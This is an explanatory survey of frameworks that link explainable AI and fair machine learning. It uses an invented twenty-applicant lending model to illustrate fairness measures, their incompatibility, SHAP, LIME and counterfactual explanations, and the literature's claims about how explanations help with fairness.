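# Frameworks linking explainable AI and fair machine learning

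## Fairness measures, explanation methods and a small lending example

Explainable AI and fair machine learning both study models that learn from past data and help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Fair machine learning measures differences in how a model treats groups or individuals, and tries to reduce the unjustified ones. Explainable AI develops ways to show why a model produced an output. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define explainability relative to an audience, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to someone who was refused a loan.

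Proposals to combine explainable AI with fair machine learning start from the hope that, when a test of outcomes shows that a model treats two groups differently, an explanation might show why. Outcome tests don't identify causes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call them "oblivious" because they use only three facts about each person: the group, the prediction and the true outcome. Two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can therefore produce exactly the same figures. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds a case where the figures show no disparity because a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, and the two effects cancel.

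Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations are useful when people can't specify a goal completely and so can't test for it directly. Fairness is one of their examples, because nobody can list in advance every confound that might make a credit score discriminatory. A person could still read the model's reasoning and notice something wrong with it.

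Some evidence that this works came from outside fairness research. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on posts held back from training, but their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Fairness researchers wanted explanations to reveal a model's reliance on features such as postcode in the same way.

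In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) doubted that explanations of individual decisions help to enforce fairness, and thought large-scale statistics were better for finding systematic bias. They cited an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which a model that mostly used inputs people considered fair became less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

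### Twenty loan applicants

An invented lender makes the definitions easier to follow. It scores each applicant on two inputs, years in the current job and whether the postcode is on a list of flagged areas:

score = 50 + 4 × (years in job), minus 10 if the postcode is flagged

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an unflagged postcode needs three years in the job (62 points), and one with a flagged postcode needs five (60 points). Ten applicants belong to group A and ten to group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity for which unjustified differences in treatment are wrong or unlawful. The model does not use group as an input. The ten-point penalty for a flagged postcode came from training the model on the loan officers' past decisions. Everyone with three or more years in the job would repay, and everyone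 with less would default.

| Group | Postcode | Years in job, approved | Years in job, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not flagged | 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 | 2 |
| A | flagged | 5 | 2 |
| B | not flagged | 6, 5, 3 | 2 |
| B | flagged | 7, 5 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |

Six of the ten people in group B live in flagged areas, compared with two of the ten in group A. Postcode is therefore a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, gives little protection.

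### Measures of fairness

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves, and Y = 1 means the person would repay. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the model approves.

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 8 of 10 applicants in group A and 5 of 10 in group B, an approval gap of 30 percentage points. American employment law uses a rougher comparison, the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises the rule: a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's approval rate is 62.5% of group A's, which is below that threshold.

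Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while making bad decisions. Suppose the lender in this example approved three more people from group B but chose them carelessly, including both applicants who would default. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 8 of 10, but two people would have debt they could not repay.

**Equal opportunity**, their own proposal, compares only the people who deserve approval:

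P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Eight people in each group would repay. The model approves all eight in group A and five in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 37.5 percentage points. The three people it wrongly rejects have flagged postcodes and have been in their jobs for four, three and three years. **Equalized odds** also requires equal approval rates among people who would default (Y = 0). The model rejects both defaulters in each group, so it meets this condition, but equalized odds still fails because equal opportunity does.

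**Predictive parity** turns the question round and starts from the people whom the model approved:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity holds here because all eight approved applicants in group A repay, and so do all five in group B. The lender could truthfully say that its approvals are equally reliable for both groups. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, note that some authors also require equal repayment rates among rejected applicants. The lender fails this stricter test because three of the five people it rejects in group B would have repaid, but neither of the two in group A would have.

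Calibration, a closely related measure for scores, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. The lending score meets this requirement because applicants from the two groups who share a score also share an outcome. Because of the postcode penalty, however, an applicant with 58 points who would default ranks above one with 52 who would repay.

All of these measures except demographic parity need the true outcome Y, which the example assumes is known. A real lender learns who repays only from the people it approved, and recorded outcomes can differ from true ones. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so measuring equal opportunity against arrests would not correct for the difference in policing.

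**Individual fairness** drops groups and compares pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people receive similar treatment, and write it as a limit on how fast decisions may change:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y for the task at hand, M(x) is the probability of each decision for x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. Suppose years in the job are the only relevant similarity. The lender approves a group A applicant with three years and rejects a group B applicant with three years. The distance between them is zero but their decisions differ, so the condition fails. If the flagged postcode counts as a relevant difference, the violation can disappear. Most of the moral judgement therefore lies in choosing d, and Dwork and colleagues concede that finding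 and justifying one is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public, perhaps set by a regulator.

**Counterfactual fairness** asks whether the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, adapted to the example:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = y | X = x, G = A)

X stands for the person's other recorded characteristics, and the arrow means that one sets the group by hand in a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what. The calculation infers the person's unobserved background from the data, changes the group, and then recomputes everything that depends on group. Editing only the group label would not change the lending score, because group isn't an input. But if segregated housing means that group influences postcode, the recomputation may change the postcode, and with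 it the score. The table of applicants doesn't show whether group influences postcode, so somebody has to supply the causal model.

"Counterfactual Fairness" uses a car insurance example to show how unawareness, or leaving race out of a model's inputs, can produce unfair prices. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

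### Why the measures conflict

The lending example satisfies predictive parity but not equal opportunity, though it could satisfy both. If the lender dropped the postcode penalty and approved everyone with three or more years, every group measure above would be equal across the two groups. This is possible because both groups have the same base rate, the share who would repay, of 8 in 10. When base rates differ, satisfying one measure can rule out satisfying another.

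Garg and colleagues derive the conflict from a simple identity. Within any group, one can count the people who are both approved and good for the money in two ways:

(share of approved people who repay) × (approval rate) = (share of repayers approved) × (base rate)

For group B this is 1 × 0.5 = 0.625 × 0.8. Suppose the base rates differ and the lender equalises both the approval rate and the share of repayers approved. The right-hand side, which is the share of repayers approved times the base rate, then differs between the groups, so the share of approved people who repay must differ too. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity therefore can't all hold when base rates differ. Even a perfect predictor breaks demographic parity, because it approves each group at its base rate.

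Pairs of measures sometimes survive, at a price:

- Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together if the shares of repayers approved stand in inverse proportion to the base rates. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, the lender must approve repayers in the first group at half the rate of the second.
- Equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together if the lender accepts different error rates among people who would default, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out.
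- Demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together under unequal base rates only if the score is useless as a predictor, according to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018).

The pair that caused the public argument was equalized odds and predictive parity. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score marked black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right and that the two findings go together. The quantities obey

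FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that prove correct, FPR the share of true negatives wrongly marked positive, and FNR the share of true positives missed. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Give both groups a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35%, figures chosen only for illustration, and the formula yields an FPR of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white ones. No adjustment of the score removes that difference while the other two figures stay equal.

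Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups for actual positives and for actual negatives only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying these conditions approximately requires data that are close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms. Someone therefore has to decide which gap between groups matters before an explanation of a model's unfairness makes sense.

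### Kinds of explanation

Some models, such as the lending score, are **readable by design** and need no separate explanation, since anyone can follow the sum. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that reading a model reveals exactly how it uses its harmless-looking inputs, but that this is not enough to certify it as fair, because those inputs may carry information about protected characteristics. The lender's formula shows the ten-point penalty for living in a flagged area, but finding out who lives in those areas requires data about the applicants.

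For models too complex to read, researchers compute a **post-hoc explanation** after training. Its quality depends on fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. The commonest sort is **feature attribution**, a score for how much each input contributed to an output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory. Reveal a person's inputs to the model one at a time, note how much each one moves the expected output, and average over every possible order. With M inputs, the value for input i is

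φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that add up the inputs' contributions, only Shapley values reproduce the model's output exactly, assign zero to absent inputs, and never lower an input's contribution when the model relies on it more.

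The group B applicant with four years in the job and a flagged postcode scores 56 points, compared with an average of 64 among the twenty applicants. For a linear score with independent inputs, each input contributes its weight times its distance from its average. Average years are 4.5, so years contribute 4 × (4 − 4.5) = −2. Four in ten applicants have a flagged postcode, so the postcode contributes −10 × (1 − 0.4) = −6. Together, these contributions account for the full 8-point difference from the average.

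But the inputs aren't independent. Applicants in flagged areas average 3.9 years in the job, and the others average 4.9. SHAP's definition uses the expected score given the features already known, which changes the attributions here. Nobody else in the pool has exactly four years, so revealing the years first takes the expected score to 56 and leaves the postcode with no contribution. Revealing the postcode first takes it to 55.5, and the years then add half a point. Averaging the two orders gives −3.75 for years and −4.25 for postcode. For the same model and applicant, the postcode's share of the drop has fallen from three quarters to just over half. Anyone who uses attributions as evidence of bias, or to split a gap between groups among the features, has to say which calculation produced them.

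LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, computes attributions differently. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model f on each, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses g to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity in g. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of L, π and Ω makes LIME return Shapley values.

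A **counterfactual explanation** gives the smallest change to a person's inputs that would change the decision. Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have brought the loan. The method searches for the closest point x′ with a different decision:

x′ = arg min d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The applicant with 56 points has two short routes to approval: one more year in the job or an unflagged postcode. Which is shorter depends on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. One more year in the job then has a distance of 0.5. The formula doesn't work for the postcode flag, because most applicants are unflagged and dividing by the median absolute deviation would mean dividing by zero. Averaging these distances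 over a group gives its burden.

They also tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For both black students in their sample, the smallest change that gave an average predicted score included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the model used race. They warn that race may still have mattered even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

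Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness because of their name. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. Counterfactual fairness compares predictions before and after changing the group in a causal model. A counterfactual explanation looks for any change that would reverse the decision, and it doesn't need a causal model.

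Explanations can also point to the data. Fragkathoulas and colleagues use "**data-based**" for work done before training, such as finding clusters or correlated inputs, and "**influence-based**" for methods that trace a prediction back to the training records that shaped it. For the lender, data-based analysis would reveal the link between postcode and group, and an influence method would identify the loan officers' decisions that produced the penalty. **Documentation** explains a model in prose and tables. For instance, developers publish a model card with a model to describe briefly its intended use, training data and performance, ideally with performance reported for each group.

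A **local** explanation covers a single decision, and a **global** one covers the model's behaviour in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations may suit searching for bias and local ones may suit justifying a particular decision. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that an explanation that is faithful near one case may be wrong about the whole model. In the lending example, switching only the postcode flag reverses five of the twenty decisions. These are the approvals of the two unflagged applicants with three years in the job and the rejections of the three people in group B who would have repaid. An auditor who checked one decision at random would have a three in four chance of picking one that switching the flag would not reverse.

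## The proposed frameworks and how to choose among them

*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a count of 28 sets of published AI principles that address explainability, 26 of which also address fairness. Researchers have proposed several frameworks for how explanations might help with fairness, but they disagree about how much help to expect.

### What explanations might contribute

Zhou, Chen and Holzinger, in *Towards Explainability for AI Fairness*, group earlier work into four viewpoints:

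- Explanations guarantee fairness, because nobody can check a decision without knowing the reasons for it.
- Explanations affect how fair people think a system is. In an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, people generally thought a system less fair when its explanations consisted of similar past cases.
- People consider some inputs fairer than others. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found eight properties that matter to them, including whether an input is relevant, whether it is reliable and whether the person chose it.
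- Counterfactuals can help people make sense of fairness. The difficulty is that it may be meaningless to change someone's race and leave everything else about them alone.

The idea that transparency guarantees fairness is the weakest of these, because the lender's formula is fully transparent and still fails equal opportunity. The view that focuses on inputs fits the example better, since a flagged postcode is irrelevant to repayment once the lender knows how long an applicant has been in their job.

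Zhou and colleagues also think an explanation can clear a system of suspected unfairness. In one dataset, men earn more than women on average but also work more hours a week, which they think makes the difference in earnings acceptable. That seems too quick, because one can ask why the hours differ. The lender could likewise point out that its approval gap disappears if one ignores postcodes, which is true but doesn't justify the gap.

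Fragkathoulas and colleagues sort methods by purpose. Some turn explanations into new measures of fairness, such as burden, while others look for the causes of a disparity or help to reduce it. Of the 21 methods they compare, 19 look for causes, 12 help to reduce unfairness and 8 supply a measure, and many do more than one of these. Fourteen rely on counterfactual explanations or recourse. Nearly all 21 deal with yes-or-no decisions or recommendations, so someone who wants to explain unfairness in predicted salaries has few methods to choose from.

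A method that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another. A counterfactual explanation can show that the applicant with 56 points would have got the loan in an unflagged area, but asking applicants to move would not make the lender fairer.

Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, checked what existing tools could do. They wrote a rubric of nine criteria in three areas:

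- On biased data, a tool should reveal over- or under-sampling, identify the most influential inputs, reveal processing steps that changed the model, and show the effect of attributes that the user marks as protected.
- On the model, it should show how the choice of model and training objective affected the result, and include some measure of fairness.
- On presentation, it should identify its intended audience, explain clearly enough for that audience to improve the model, and offer more than one type of explanation.

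They trained three models on 6,167 COMPAS records and applied four tools. IBM's AI Explainability 360, a toolkit of more than nine explanation methods, met six criteria. LIME met three. The importance scores from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, met two. The coefficients of a logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the lending score, also met two. No tool revealed processing problems or showed the effect of attributes marked as protected or of the choice of model.

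These marks are generous because a tool earned one for having a feature, however well it worked. LIME got a mark for revealing imbalanced data, although Alikhademi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that it can't detect biased data. The logistic regression shows why identifying influential inputs isn't enough. Its coefficients made it obvious that being under 25 and being African American pushed people most strongly towards a high-risk label. But if the developers had left race out, they could easily have missed its proxies.

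Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, wanted systems to explain their fairness as well as their decisions, because someone who receives an unfavorable decision from a supposedly fair system may reasonably ask how it is fair. Their framework, *Interpretability for Fairness*, has two conditions. The developers must state in plain language which kind of fairness they aim for and how they weigh it against other goals. The system must then relate each decision to those goals in terms that any reasonable person could accept. For example, if it lowers someone's income figure from $40,000 to $35,000 before scoring, it must explain how a fair process led to that change. They knew of no fair-learning method that met both conditions.

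They also consider systems whose ordinary explanations clash with their fairness goals. Suppose a system selects someone partly to equalise rates between groups. Mentioning the person's ethnicity may be demeaning, but leaving it out makes the explanation worse. Under their other framework, *Fairness and Interpretations*, the system would tell the person that it can't give an ordinary explanation and offer the fairness explanation instead. They leave open how to decide whether an explanation is reasonable, which makes it hard to test a system against the framework.

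### Outcomes and processes

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues looked at how often researchers used explanations to investigate bias in language processing. They searched the field's main archive for papers that cited common explanation methods and contained "fair", "fairness" or "bias". Many authors mentioned bias as a motive, but only a handful applied an explanation method to it. All of those used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to only a few examples as a demonstration. Papers found by other routes brought the total to seven, almost all about hate speech.

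Balkır and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations may fail to reveal bias. Someone who uses local explanations has to choose which decisions to examine, and so needs to suspect a bias before looking for it. People may also fail to recognise the bias when they see it. If a hate speech classifier wrongly flags a tweet in which someone reclaims a slur about their own group, an explanation that highlights the slur will seem to justify the decision to anyone unfamiliar with the practice. And some unfairness doesn't show up in individual words. For example, training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others.

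More recent results are somewhat better. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether explanations help people detect biased predictions about hate speech and found that two kinds of attribution did well. One uses the weights that a model's attention mechanism gives to each word, and the other removes a word and records how the output changes.

Of the reasons Balkır and colleagues give, the one that matters most for the frameworks is that almost all fairness metrics judge only outcomes, while explanations are meant to reveal the process. For a system that sorts CVs, outcome fairness might mean equal acceptance rates for men and women, and procedural fairness might mean that the system considers only skills and ignores names and pronouns. Procedural fairness has few precise definitions, so researchers usually just check whether the model relies on words linked to a protected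 attribute. At best, this leads to a model that ignores the attribute, and Balkır and colleagues suspect that this approach has the same weakness as fairness through unawareness.

In the lending example, the lender's model passes this check because it doesn't use group, but it fails equal opportunity. Suppose the lender kept the postcode penalty but added eight points for everyone in group B. All eight people who would repay in each group would then get a loan, as would one person in group B who would default. The equal opportunity gap would be zero, but the model would fail the check because it uses group explicitly.

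Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found that making a model fairer did not improve its explanations, or vice versa. They tested this on 10,000 short biographies of people in five medical occupations and on 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained some language models with five methods for improving fairness, and others with three methods that make a model base its prediction only on a short passage it selects. They measured fairness by comparing accuracy across genders for the biographies, and across Eastern European and other defendant states for the court cases. They measured explanation quality partly by how well the words or paragraphs a model relied on matched those that human annotators or an automatic procedure had marked as relevant.

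They also ran a more extreme version, in which every nurse and psychologist in the training data was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Almost all the models, including those trained for fairness, scored zero on male nurses. The attributions correctly showed the reason in this case, which was that words such as "she" and "Mrs." counted strongly towards nurse. But only the method that replaced gendered words and names in the data before training solved the task reliably, with scores above 60 out of 100 for male nurses and female surgeons.

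### Shared methods and conflicts

Despite their different goals, the two fields use many of the same techniques:

| Technique | Use in explaining decisions | Use in studying fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Divide one prediction among the inputs | Divide a gap between groups among the inputs |
| Counterfactuals | Find the smallest change that reverses a decision | Compare the size of that change across groups |
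| Causal graphs | Predict what else changes when a person acts on advice | Separate a protected attribute's direct influence from its influence through other inputs |
| Influence estimates | Trace a prediction to training records | Find the training records whose removal would reduce unfairness most |

Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe the conversion for Shapley values. The calculation averages over subsets of inputs in the same way, but it divides up a measure of unfairness instead of the model's output. Developers can therefore often adapt software they already have for explaining predictions. The arbitrary choices in the original calculation, such as how to treat correlated inputs, also carry over.

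*Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys where explainability and fairness help each other and where they conflict. For example, people can find and debate a bias more easily in a model they can read. Fairness constraints can also stop a model from becoming too complex, which sometimes makes it easier to read.

More surprisingly, simplifying a model can conflict with fairness. One theorem covers models that divide all possible applicants into cells and are simplified by merging cells without regard to group. For every non-trivial simplification of this kind, there is a more complex model that is both more accurate and fairer. Suppose the lender approved everyone with an unflagged postcode and rejected everyone else. It would approve eight people in group A and four in group B, and make the right decision for 12 of the 20. If it split the flagged cell in two and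 also approved flagged applicants with three or more years in the job, it would approve nine people in each group, removing the approval gap, and make the right decision for 18.

A simpler model isn't always less fair, though. Dropping the postcode from the actual lending score makes it both simpler and fairer. Ferry and colleagues report that, in experiments, models that were easier to interpret often performed worse at a given level of fairness, but how much worse depended on the data and the training method. Other work found that strict limits on a model's size can harm minority groups the most.

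Methods for improving fairness can also make models harder to explain. Some transform the inputs into values that mean nothing to people, who then can't interpret even a simple model that uses them. A lender would face this problem if it replaced "years in job" with a scrambled version that carried less information about an applicant's group.

Separate research examines whether the explanations themselves are fair, for instance whether they are equally accurate for each group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes five axioms for fair explanations. It argues that equal attributions across groups aren't enough, because some groups may be less able to understand an explanation or act on it. It also argues that nobody can establish from observed data that explanations are fair without making assumptions about causes.

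### Seven claims about the benefits

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) collects researchers' claims about what explanations do for fairness. In September 2022, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues searched a large publication database and a preprint server for work from 2016 onwards, using terms for explanation, fairness and AI, and found 1,003 records. They removed articles that used "explain" or "fair" in unrelated senses, most reviews, and anything too vague to contain a claim, which left 122. They then followed citations to and from these articles, which brought the total to 175.

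They then coded the claims in each article, noting the reasoning and evidence behind them. They merged these initially narrow codes until each claim belonged to exactly one of seven categories, then rechecked every claim. Of the 175 articles, 84 tested methods on data, 76 made conceptual arguments and 29 studied people, with some doing more than one. Twenty-nine is a small number for a literature that so often makes claims about what people will do. Leaving out the vaguest articles probably makes the literature look more precise than it is.

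The table gives the seven claims and the number of articles the survey's appendix lists on each side. Some articles appear on both sides. "Formal" fairness means fairness according to a mathematical measure such as demographic parity.

| Claim: explanations ... | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | 17 | 2 |
| let people report on formal fairness | 61 | 10 |
| let people analyse the sources of formal unfairness | 44 | 2 |
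| let people reduce formal unfairness | 39 | 2 |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | 48 | 39 |
| improve people's perceptions of fairness | 22 | 7 |
| let people put their own notions of fairness into practice | 21 | 2 |

Deck and colleagues distinguish between observing unfairness, which they call an epistemic goal, and changing it, a substantial one. Reporting unfairness and analysing its sources are ways of observing it. Reducing it means changing the model, the data or the decisions. The distinction matters because a method can succeed at one and fail at the other, as with the biographies of nurses and surgeons.

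Deck and colleagues argue that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in general, though other authors have claimed one or the other. Anyone can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, so that kind of fairness doesn't require explanations. A person can also understand a decision perfectly and still find it unfair. Deck and colleagues worry that general claims of necessity or sufficiency encourage people to trust current methods more than they should.

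**Reporting.** Researchers typically use LIME or SHAP to check whether a model relies on a protected attribute, or look for pairs of people whose decisions differ only because of that attribute. Jain and colleagues took low importance for protected attributes as a guarantee of demographic parity. But low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity, because other inputs may act as proxies and base rates may differ. In the lending example, group has exactly zero importance, yet the approval gap is 30 points.

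Deck and colleagues also object to the moral assumption behind these reports, that using a protected attribute is always wrong. Students with more money can pay for tutoring and retake an admissions test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this. A fair process also involves more than ignoring protected attributes. Leventhal's older work on organisations lists six elements: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and the chance to correct mistakes. An explanation may help suppress bias, but correcting mistakes requires something like an appeals process.

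Some methods look for individual training records that cause unfairness, and others look for features that cause it. Either way, the analyst has to choose a definition of fairness first, and the results depend on that definition's assumptions. Causal graphs also require assumptions about which variables influence which. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether it makes sense to treat sex as a separate cause, because in their view many of the things a graph would show as effects of sex are part of what sex means in society.

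**Reducing unfairness.** Developers can drop an input that an explanation has identified as a source of unfairness, or penalise the model during training for relying on it. Either change will be misdirected if the explanation is wrong, and can also make the model less fair when patterns differ between groups. For example, the language of hate speech varies with its target, so a classifier made to ignore the target may keep only the patterns that work for the largest group.

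**Informing judgement.** This is the most disputed claim, with 39 articles against it. For an auditor who cares only about the distribution of outcomes, an explanation may be unnecessary or even misleading. Several models may also fit the data about equally well but have different explanations, so a company could pick the one that looks most innocent. Affected people are in a worse position because they usually see one explanation of one decision. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that someone in that position, without direct access to the model, can't detect a false explanation.

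**Improving perceptions.** People sometimes rate a system as fairer when they get an explanation, but Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that ratings depended mainly on whether people liked the outcome. Other experiments found that explanations increased trust even when the scenario had prepared participants to see the model as unfair. A company might welcome that added trust, but it is hard to see why anyone else should. Deck and colleagues think the goal should be calibrated perceptions, in which people consider a system fair only if it is.

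**Acting on one's own notion of fairness.** A loan officer might see from an explanation that a recommendation is unfair and overrule it. Deck and colleagues found little evidence that this works. LIME and SHAP show whether a model uses a protected attribute, which is a poor guide to whether the decision is fair, and people who see explanations often rely on the model too much or too little. The legal requirement for a human in the loop may then only lend authority to the model's recommendations. In a later study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tried a more relevant cue, a chart of how much each feature contributed to the model's overall bias.

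The objections vary in strength. Those about proxies and base rates are mathematical and apply to any method based only on the importance of protected attributes. The objections about human judgement rest on a modest number of experiments, and better explanations might change the results. Most of the objections concern what people conclude from an explanation, so a narrower conclusion might still be justified.

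### Choosing a method

Deck and colleagues end by asking authors to be specific about four things: what kind of explanation method they use, which fairness goal it serves, how exactly it helps, and who benefits. The same questions work as a procedure for choosing a method, if one takes them in roughly the opposite order:

1. **Who** will use the explanation, and what can that person see and change?
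2. **Which** fairness goal does the person have? If it concerns only outcomes, measure those before looking for an explanation.
3. **How** will the explanation lead to the goal? Write down what the person will do differently after seeing it, and whether this means observing unfairness or changing it.
4. **What** method supplies the information needed for that step, and what would make its answer misleading?

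Starting with the method, as most of the literature does, makes it easy to end up with an answer to a question nobody asked.

**The developer** can see the formula, the training data and each applicant's group, and can change the model. Suppose the goal is equal opportunity, which the lender fails. The explanation should help the developer find which input causes the gap, change how the model uses it, and measure the gap again. This formula is short enough that the developer can find the cause by reading it, and dropping the postcode penalty closes the gap. For a complex model, the developer would need a method that divides the gap among the inputs, because an ordinary SHAP explanation divides individual scores.

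The lender's case is unusually easy. If a developer dropped postcode from a larger model and retrained it on the same loan officers' decisions, another input might take its place. It would then make sense to trace the gap back to the training records. In some other portfolio, postcode might really predict repayment, and the developer would have to decide whether the gain in accuracy justified the gap, because no explanation can settle that question.

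**The auditor** can see decisions and groups, and perhaps submit test cases, but can't change the model. Applying the four-fifths rule requires no explanation, because the approval rates alone show that the lender fails it. An explanation becomes useful when the lender claims to have a good reason for the difference. The auditor would then test that reason, preferably by submitting cases to the model directly, because the lender has an interest in which explanations the auditor sees.

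The auditor has to choose these tests carefully. Changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision, but this doesn't prove the decisions are fair. Setting every postcode to unflagged closes the approval gap, as dropping the penalty would. Setting every postcode to flagged gives seven approvals in group A and four in group B, so the gap is still 30 points. The penalty then applies to everyone and raises the requirement to five years in the job, which fewer people in group B meet. Both results are correct, so an auditor who reports how much of the gap is due to postcode has to say which comparison produced the figure.

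**The rejected applicant** with four years in the job and 56 points can see only one decision and can't change the model. This person might want to get a loan later or contest the refusal. The counterfactual with an extra year in the job is useful for the first goal, known as recourse, while contesting the refusal calls for the one with an unflagged postcode.

The lender has a reason to give only the first of these, since it is true and helpful and reveals nothing embarrassing. John-Mathews found in an experiment that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfairness. An applicant who wants to contest a decision should therefore be able to ask for the effect of a particular input, instead of receiving whichever counterfactual the lender selects. Even then, one applicant can't tell from a single refusal that everyone the model wrongly rejects is in group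 B. Showing that requires figures like the auditor's.

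## Matching each source of bias to an explanation that could show it

Two models can fail women in similar ways for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may do nothing for the other. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker trains a model on CVs and people's ratings of them, and finds that it rarely recommends women. Adding more women's CVs doesn't help, because the model is still learning from the same human ratings.

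The lender is in the co-worker's position. It trained its model on loan officers' past decisions, and training it on more of those decisions would produce the same ten-point penalty for a flagged postcode. Choosing an explanation therefore requires some idea of where the bias could have come from.

### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag describe seven sources of harm:

- **Historical bias** arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. Models that learn word meanings from news articles associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
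- **Representation bias** arises when the training data contain too few examples of some people or things. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China. Models trained on it recognise a bridegroom less reliably in pictures from Pakistan or India.
- **Measurement bias** arises when a recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, or is a worse stand-in for some groups. Arrests are a poor measure of crime where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily.
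- **Aggregation bias** arises when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. In tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, some apparently aggressive phrases were a local rapper's lyrics.
- **Learning bias** arises when a choice made in training widens differences in performance. A model that developers shrink to save memory keeps what it learned about common features and loses more of what it learned about rare ones.
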